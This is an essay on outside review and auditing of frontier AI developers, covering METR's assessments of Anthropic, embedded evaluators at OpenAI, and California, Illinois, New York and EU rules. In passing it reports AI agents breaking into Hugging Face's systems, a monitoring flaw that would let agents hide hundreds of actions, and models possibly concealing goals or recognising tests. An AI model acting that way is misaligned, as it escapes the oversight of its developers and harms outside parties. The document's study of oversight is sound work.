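An outside reviewer can easily request the documents and interview the people who wrote them. Anthropic's August Risk Report, for example, sets out the company's case on misaligned AI as eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But the eight claims form a single argument, so the reviewer has no set of cases to sample, and two competent experts could disagree about whether the argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may have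 very different ideas of good risk assessment. Even if the reviewer thought the argument was weak, the company could reply that it had only said what it expected to achieve.

A reviewer can still check many of the facts behind the argument. Part of Anthropic's case is that it monitors how staff use its models and can block some dangerous actions. The reviewer could take a random week and see whether the monitoring covered every internal use, how many alerts it produced and whether anybody read them. If the monitoring had been off for three days, that would be a clear finding. But a reviewer who confirmed every such fact would still have to judge whether together they make sabotage unlikely enough. (The Risk Report also includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment. This may catch mistakes, but Anthropic's own product is hardly an independent reviewer.)

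Homewood and colleagues recommend rewriting vague promises as conditional ones. For example, an earlier version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to consult outside experts before making a final decision on a model's capabilities. The company could instead name the test results that would oblige it to consult them. Until it does, the reviewer should list any untestable clauses so that readers don't assume the company met them.

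### Following a framework and having a good one

A company can comply fully with a bad policy. Suppose a developer promises to test each model's knowledge of biological weapons with 20 multiple-choice questions. A compliance reviewer can confirm that staff asked all 20 and recorded the answers correctly. Whether 20 questions can detect a dangerous model is a question of adequacy, which a biologist would have to answer. Conversely, Anthropic broke its policy when it finished a round of tests three days late, but the delay probably put nobody in danger.

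Homewood and colleagues deal only with compliance. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whether the policy itself is adequate as well, but recognise that this requires meaningful standards for judging a company. For areas such as protecting models from theft, auditors can borrow established security standards. They have much less guidance on how much evidence should be enough to show that a model won't deceive its developers.

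If an auditor assesses both whether a company follows its safety framework and whether that framework is strict enough, the auditor should give a separate verdict on each. A single "pass" would let a company with an undemanding framework look as good as one with a strict framework. It would also hide the most worrying case, in which a company follows its framework fully and is still dangerous.

### Leaks, costs and the shortage of reviewers

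Developers worry that reviewers will leak secrets or have them stolen. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That count covers third parties in general, so it doesn't show how risky reviewers are. They also describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to get into Capital One's customer data.

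A company can reduce the danger by vetting reviewers, recording every file they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised reading room. Brundage and colleagues add that some secure computing systems let outsiders test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, although Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have so far tried this only on small systems. A review may also uncover security weaknesses the company can then fix. Anthropic, at least, seems to consider the risk manageable, since its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a team from METR now has access similar to an employee's.

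Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2 and several million dollars a year at the top two levels, but they stress that these figures are very uncertain. The figures may be too low for a large company, since Facebook's privacy assessor spent more than 200,000 hours on a single report, which would come to $20 million even at $100 an hour. A leading developer could afford that, but a small one might struggle to pay for an audit, because some of the expense is the same whatever the company's size.

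Finding good reviewers may be harder than paying them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that people who understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity are rare. Anthropic says evaluators need to understand how tests of AI models can go wrong and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Many people with the right experience presumably got it at AI developers, so the requirement not to own shares may exclude some of them.

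The shortage also creates conflicts of interest. Homewood and colleagues advise against hiring a reviewer that sells the company other services, such as model evaluations, yet their more ambitious option includes an evaluation firm. If that firm had already tested the company's models, it could be reviewing its own work. The company could avoid this by hiring different evaluators for the tests and the review, if enough are available.

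Employees may not tell reviewers the truth, because they fear their managers or because they own shares that would lose value if a release were late. Microsoft's first review of its work for the Israeli military shows why reviewers should check what staff say against other records.

The strongest reason to hesitate about outside review is that it can give false comfort. A reviewer who wants to keep a client may be too generous, and even accurate findings go out of date quickly because developers change their models so often. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding should list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. They would also require funding from a source other than the developer, but only from AAL-3 upwards. Routine audits proved unreliable in the Gujarat experiment, which suggests introducing that requirement at a much lower level.

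### Would companies promise less?

If an outside reviewer will test every promise, a company has a reason to make fewer of them. A lawyer preparing for a review might change "will" to "may" throughout the framework, and the company would pass without changing what it does. A more careful developer could fail because it had promised more. Homewood and colleagues want companies to replace optional wording with firm conditions, but doing so gives reviewers more ways to find a company at fault.

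Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral promise to pause looks like an example. Nathan Calvin includes it in a list of complaints about the company, which thezvi reproduced.

However, the timing doesn't support blaming outside review. Anthropic's old policy already promised reviews of its procedures, and the company gave competition as its reason for the change. It has since given outsiders more power over reviews. Anthropic says that in April it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Google DeepMind and xAI also weakened their frameworks in 2025, though neither had promised to let an outsider check its compliance, so companies evidently have other reasons to promise less.

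Companies could still weaken their safety policies once outside reviews become common and a bad result drives customers away. A modest promise that somebody checks may be worth more than an ambitious, unchecked one to a customer who wants to know what a company will do, but it does little for the public if it leaves out the main danger. Auditors could also judge companies against the industry's best practices, so that companies gain less by weakening their own policies. This works only if someone other than the companies sets those standards.

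A simpler safeguard is for the review to cover changes to the policy. A review of the year to October 2026 would cover six versions of Anthropic's policy. The reviewer could judge each decision by the version in force that day, and list every promise the company had dropped or softened since the last review, with the reason it gave. The company could still promise less, but readers would see the weakened promises in the same report that said it had passed.

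## What access have outside reviewers of AI developers had, and what have they reported?

AI developers have let outsiders test their models for several years. OpenAI, for example, has supported independent tests before release since GPT-4. In 2025 Anthropic also showed outsiders some of its internal documents, and reviewers' access grew quickly in 2026. Most of the published reviews come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It has usually agreed with the companies that the risk from their current models was low, while criticising the evidence they offered. It has mostly examined how dangerous the models are, and only occasionally whether a company is keeping to its own safety framework.

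### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning that a model acts against its developer's wishes in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the full report alongside the version meant for the public, a review by one of Anthropic's own teams, samples of test data, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 hadn't crossed a threshold for autonomy. A small METR team could also question Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel.

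METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on tests. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether they described things differently. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it finished the review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is weak evidence.

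Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and developers check such reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks innocent, the model may learn to hide its intentions. Anthropic first told METR that there had been negligible pressure of this kind in training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic apparently hadn't known this when it first answered, so a reviewer who only filed the checklist would have recorded an honest mistake as fact.

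METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be acting on bad goals without putting them into words. Anthropic fixed other problems that METR had raised before the report was published. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor. Anthropic made fairly small redactions to its report and marked each one, and METR considered them justified. Because METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic checked METR's review before publication, but Anthropic made no changes.

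METR's next review, of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, took about three weeks in February and March 2026. METR says in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that it asked for more information on over two dozen points. Anthropic redacted five passages from its public report. METR found the redactions reasonable overall, but thought the company could have published part of one with little downside. METR also reworded one minor criticism so that it revealed less about how Anthropic had trained the model. This time Anthropic had a general right to veto the review, an arrangement METR hoped to avoid in future.

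METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. METR suspected that the model could often tell when it was being tested.

METR also criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees believed the model could be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But three of them had originally said this was likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their minds after the company followed up with them, and METR couldn't tell how much the follow-up had pressured them. Anthropic had published the original answers in another document, so anyone who read both documents could have noticed the difference.

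In May 2026, METR (2026) was more critical of a different report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

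METR's agreement in both 2026 reviews depended partly on what had happened since Opus 4.6 came out. In March it wrote that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence that the release was safe, but Anthropic didn't have it when it decided to release the model.

### Three weeks and six days at OpenAI

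For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The report covers the risk from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, inside the companies that build them.

Researchers have also tried to defeat the software that watches those agents. In March, according to METR's publication list, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, then sent one researcher each to OpenAI for similar work from July 21 to August 11. They could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they used its devices, which stayed in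 the building.

Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators had no independent right to disclose any redactions, so readers couldn't tell whether the summary was complete, unlike with METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic.

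METR's other work at OpenAI that summer came after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Mother Jones reports that they initially had two days on site and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, which is at most 18 working days between the three of them.

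There was far too much material to read in that time. In their report, published in August, the researchers acknowledged that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the AI's analyses often missed key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also said that researchers lacked good ways to work out what a group of agents is trying to do. (The parent company of Mother Jones, which was sceptical of the inquiry, is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

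METR put the word "brief" in the report's title. The researchers deserve credit for being open about these limits. Companies seldom are in their summaries of reviews they have commissioned. But future investigators will have the same problem, because agents can produce records faster than people can read them. A partial solution is for people to check a random sample of the AI's analyses against the original records and publish the error rate.

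### The dispute over publication

By October the companies and their reviewers were arguing over what reviewers could publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over this, because they feared losing trade secrets and worried that a reviewer's employees might take what they learned to a rival. The fear of losing secrets had some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen its key to some public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

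Outside review is difficult because a company's most valuable secrets are often also the evidence reviewers need to assess risk. For example, to judge whether a model has learned to hide its reasoning, a reviewer needs to know how the company trained it, and competitors want the same information.

On October 14 METR proposed that developers should allow private interviews with staff, let reviewers publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its own terms the next day. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with the talks said the company had recently become more open in the negotiations. It now has three tiers of reviewer:

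- In the first tier, reviewers investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August Risk Report on these terms.
- Second-tier reviewers receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the reviewers can challenge in public.
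- Third-tier reviewers have similar publication rights, along with access like an employee's. METR is the only one so far.

Six METR staff have Anthropic computers and office space. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. The METR staff don't have access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are built. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, without revealing the redacted information.

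Anthropic compared this to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison slightly overstates METR's independence, because Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't ask them to leave.

METR accepts no payment from Anthropic or other companies for assessing risks, although companies give it access to their models and free tokens, the units they use to charge for model use. In August it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. Refusing payment from the companies it reviews removes the incentive that did most to corrupt factory audits in Gujarat, but a reviewer that wants to be invited back still has some reason to soften its criticism.

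### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

On November 5, METR published its most important report on Anthropic so far. The report can't be used to judge how well the new terms work, because the project began on August 12, under older terms. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish also described the project as separate from the embedded evaluators, in comments published by ETV Bharat.

METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on this for 11 weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours, a little over half what auditors spent at AstraZeneca. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that they didn't have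 unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, although they saw test results for some of those models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was.

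In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR's approach to self-reports is sensible, and more cautious than Anthropic's use of its survey of 16 employees.

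Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and used it on "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might well have reached a different conclusion. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

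McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and show other developers how to go faster, making the risks worse. That is a good argument for withholding technical methods from the public, but it doesn't explain why a second independent expert couldn't see the same evidence in confidence and say whether METR's conclusions were reasonable.

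This finding would be easier to trust if it were unfavourable to Anthropic, but it is also hard to tell whether it was. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and faster progress may attract investors as much as it worries regulators.

### OpenAI's promise of employee-like access

On September 12, after Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. He said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

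Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training runs.

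Goodfire's role looks least like an audit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the role resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

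Apollo published the most detailed terms of the four, which makes it the best one to compare with METR's team at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models could subvert OpenAI's control undetected |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Information it withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
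| Access to staff | Staff can share information as with a colleague | OpenAI approves staff in advance; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Messages and tools | Internal tools on a par with Anthropic's own risk teams | No internal Slack, according to a critic |
| Publication | No veto; redactions in defined categories, which METR can criticise | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

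Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find this in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it before publishing it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

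What happened in Microsoft's first review gives some support for this rule. The restriction on unapproved staff is harder to defend, because an employee with a serious concern may be willing to approach an outsider only if the company doesn't find out.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations really seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Mother Jones reports that Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October.

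OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. According to its announcement, assessors may see materials including source code, training data and unreleased versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs.

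This is more access than most outsiders have ever had at OpenAI. But the lack of an industry standard doesn't answer the criticism, which holds OpenAI to Altman's own phrase. An ordinary employee can presumably read internal messages and question colleagues without first getting the company's approval. An auditor using those two abilities as criteria would find that OpenAI had not yet kept the promise.

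OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it could still keep the promise later. Mowshowitz is glad the work is happening at all and considers the four organisations credible. But OpenAI linked the programme to its White House Accord commitments without mentioning Altman's pledge, which looks to him like a retreat.

OpenAI and Apollo had published enough of the terms for critics to find this gap without a leak, by comparing those terms with the pledge.

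### Which reviews tested compliance with a policy?

None of these reviews set out to check whether a developer had followed its safety framework as a whole. They tested several different things.

| Work | What reviewers tested | Did they test compliance with a published policy? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluations before release, such as those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 | The models | No |
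| METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports | The company's claims about risk | No, though METR saw evidence on one threshold |
| Attacks on monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI | Whether a safeguard works | No |
| The Hugging Face inquiry | How agents behaved in one incident | No |
| METR's November review of Anthropic's section on automated research | A claim about risk, and whether models had crossed a threshold | In part |
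| The four assessments announced by OpenAI | Models, training and safeguards | Not in the announced plans |

In the 2025 review, METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the sabotage report or the documents behind it. Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of anyone breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy in connection with sabotage risks. METR had only the company's answer to this compliance question, whereas a compliance reviewer would ask to see the log of reports.

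In its November review, METR used a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report and extensive internal data to judge that the July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was describing her colleagues' research, went further. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as saying that the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Five days after METR published, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold.

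The timing doesn't prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind, since the company had its own data and had already promised an analysis. But the episode shows that outsiders can test a clause of a safety policy when the clause contains a threshold and the company opens its records. METR judged only whether the models had reached the threshold. Somebody would still have to check whether Anthropic then did everything its policy requires.

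METR's team at Anthropic could do this kind of audit, because its terms allow it to publish on the company's practices as well as its models. The assessors at OpenAI have a narrower scope. None of their announced assignments would cover, for example, whether OpenAI's leaders waited for the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation before releasing a model.

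## What do laws and agreements require of AI developers and their auditors?

Anthropic and OpenAI now voluntarily let outsiders work inside their companies, but a law can require such access. A law can also make a voluntary policy enforceable, either by requiring a developer to follow the framework it publishes or by punishing false statements about it. California already does both. But most of the new rules rely on regulators, employees or journalists to notice a breach. Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028.

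### California makes the framework binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the official digest reprinted in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

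The words "comply with" matter most for an audit, because they make it illegal under SB 53 for a developer to break its own framework. If the law required only publication, a developer could satisfy it with a document that its staff never opened. The state's attorney general can seek penalties in court, and the law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum at $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company covered. Several violations could add up, though. Fortune (2026) reported that penalties could reach millions of dollars if the Midas Project was right about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating.

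SB 53 lists the subjects that a framework must address, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security, internal governance and the use of outside assessors. The developer decides what to promise on each subject, so it can limit what it has to comply with by promising less. It may also change the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

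Whether a broken promise violates this part of SB 53 also depends on which document contains it. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears in its Responsible Scaling Policy but not in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, it might not have violated this part of the law. SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk or whether it is following its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. An executive who claimed that the company had kept every promise in its policy could therefore create a legal problem even if the broken promise did not.

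Employees are the law's main source of information about breaches. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a substantial danger or a violation of the act to the authorities. Because breaking the framework is a violation, a safety researcher can report a skipped test without proving that anybody was in danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to directors and officers every quarter. Employees who aren't responsible for assessing or managing these risks, such as a salesperson who sees an engineer bypass a safeguard for a big customer, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

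Large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and they must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Legislature exempted these documents, along with employees' reports, from the public records law. There are good reasons to keep descriptions of a model's weaknesses from attackers, but the exemption also means journalists can't compare the summaries with what the companies say in public.

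SB 53 also defines critical incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, although a separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without hurting anyone, so SB 53 arguably did not require a report. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

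Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report written with 12 others, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering government to verify their claims. The trusting half is in place. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen the system for evaluating and assessing developers, and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. (Two of the people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.)

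### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and follows a similar model. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report a serious incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Its staff may notice more than an attorney general who waits for tips, but New York does not require a yearly independent audit.

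Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, requires AI developers to commission yearly third-party audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Developers must also implement, publish and annually update a framework on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and internal governance. The act sets rules on what auditors can see, how long records must be kept and what the public can read. The Transparency Coalition is an advocacy group that offered advice on the bill's wording.

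The value of these audits depends on how auditors interpret the duty to "implement" a framework. The coalition thinks outside auditors need access to a developer's internal systems to verify that it is following the law. An auditor who tests whether an Illinois developer has implemented its framework should therefore read release records and security logs, not just the company's website. A less thorough auditor might accept a procedure manual as proof of implementation.

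In Virginia, legislators have asked a state commission to recommend a licensing system for AI auditors, which they could consider in early 2027.

### California's rules for auditors

California regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which sets up a compulsory register of auditors, and SB 813, which creates a voluntary higher tier. According to a legal guide published on Mondaq, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California after January 1, 2029 without registering. This is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

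Because SB 53 legally requires a large developer to follow its framework, a review of its compliance would probably be a covered audit, but a test of whether a model can help someone make a virus probably wouldn't be. The California Legislature's *SB 813* counts universities and non-profits as possible auditors, so METR might have to register before checking whether a developer was following its framework, but not before testing a model.

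An auditor who registers must list its qualifications, its services and the laws it audits against, and supply a written procedure that refers to recognised standards. It must also keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which is useful because a later investigator could use them to check whether a favourable opinion had been reasonable.

Under the independence rules, an auditor can't have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it can't evaluate its own earlier work. It can't assign anyone who had material responsibility for the audit's subject at the company in the previous 12 months. Auditors also can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards, as the Global Network Initiative does with its assessors,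 but legislators dropped this, according to CalMatters. Licensed accountants can satisfy some of the independence and reporting rules through their existing regulation, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. The company may still choose and pay its auditor, which the Gujarat experiment suggests is a serious weakness.

Each report must set out the audit's scope, results, supporting evidence and limitations, and the remedies for any deficiencies. It must include a signed statement of compliance with the law. It must also state whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

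That last item covers operating effectiveness, but it compares conduct with internal guidance rather than with the public promise, so contractors who followed Meta's chatbot standards exactly would have passed. An auditor of an AI developer can avoid this problem by treating the published framework as one of the internal standards.

The definition of an audit in SB 813 changed as the bill moved through the California Legislature. In a version analysed by a State Assembly committee, a covered audit could verify whether an AI system or model complied with state law. The final definition concerns the controls needed for compliance. This gives a cautious auditor more room to avoid saying whether a company obeyed the law, because the auditor can report that the company has good controls instead.

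The auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and the official digest of AB 1405 mentions no duty to publish it. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. But they would find it hard to recognise a bad audit without seeing the report.

SB 813 lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risks as independent verification organisations. They must report every year on their methods, governance and funding. Companies may reuse earlier audits to meet substantially similar requirements, though Mondaq notes that someone would first have to check for differences.

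An earlier draft of the law offered developers a much larger reward for hiring such a body. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if an approved body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and anyone injured by the model would have had to overcome that presumption. The enacted law makes an audit only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by a model. This seems the better rule, because a company shouldn't get near-immunity by having a lenient auditor, but it leaves developers with less reason to pay for an audit that nobody requires.

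BSA, a software industry association, welcomed August 24 amendments that removed the state's role in setting minimum compliance and safety standards and made clear that developers do not need an audit to operate in California. It still thought a state framework for verification organisations was premature. This objection has some merit, since few organisations have done such work. But without common standards, two registered auditors could judge the same framework by quite different criteria.

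On September 18 Newsom issued an executive order that brought forward some of the deadlines. The state must now publish the criteria for verification organisations by May 1, 2027, and open the register during 2027. The order also required recommendations by November 16, 2026, prepared with national experts, on four ideas:

- placing verification organisations on site at frontier developers;
- having them verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
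- a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government could verify;
- reporting loss-of-control events as critical incidents.

Verifying frameworks would come closest to a compulsory compliance review, provided the verifiers examined how staff used the framework as well as its text. Reporting every loss of control would close the gap in SB 53 that the Hugging Face attack exposed.

### The EU's code and its new powers

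The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose AI, with extra ones for the most powerful models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they are meeting these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show compliance in some other way.

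Under the safety chapter, signatories promise to write a framework, implement it and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. At least every 12 months, they must assess whether the framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, and record each departure with the reasons. This is the most direct requirement in these texts to compare a framework with practice, but the company conducts the assessment itself. An outsider could start testing the assessment with the list of departures, since a developer that reports none after a busy year may not have checked thoroughly.

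Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models for the most serious risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search properly, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and find nobody suitable. Good evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could apply often. Because the duty is to test models, an evaluator could complete the work without checking whether managers had followed the release procedure.

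Companies need to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce a risk. California's requirement to publish a framework has no such condition.

The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the act since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through its interface or source code, and appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, that is much more than California's $1 million penalty. The Commission could demand release memos and compare them with the framework, but nothing requires an outsider to make this comparison on a schedule, whereas the Digital Services Act requires yearly audits.

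### Washington and the White House Accord

The federal government has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, in May 2025 congressional leaders considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate rejected almost unanimously. When a similar ban was proposed for the annual defence bill, 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

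These efforts do not appear to have displaced SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. In November 2026, the Carnegie report treated SB 53 as a law in effect and advised California on how to implement it. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported the same month that members of Congress were debating a bill to require independent security audits of the most powerful models. A federal law could still override the states' rules. That could help or hurt, depending on whether the federal audits covered more than security.

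The main federal measure for now is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on September 29, 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, though no court can enforce it, and said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

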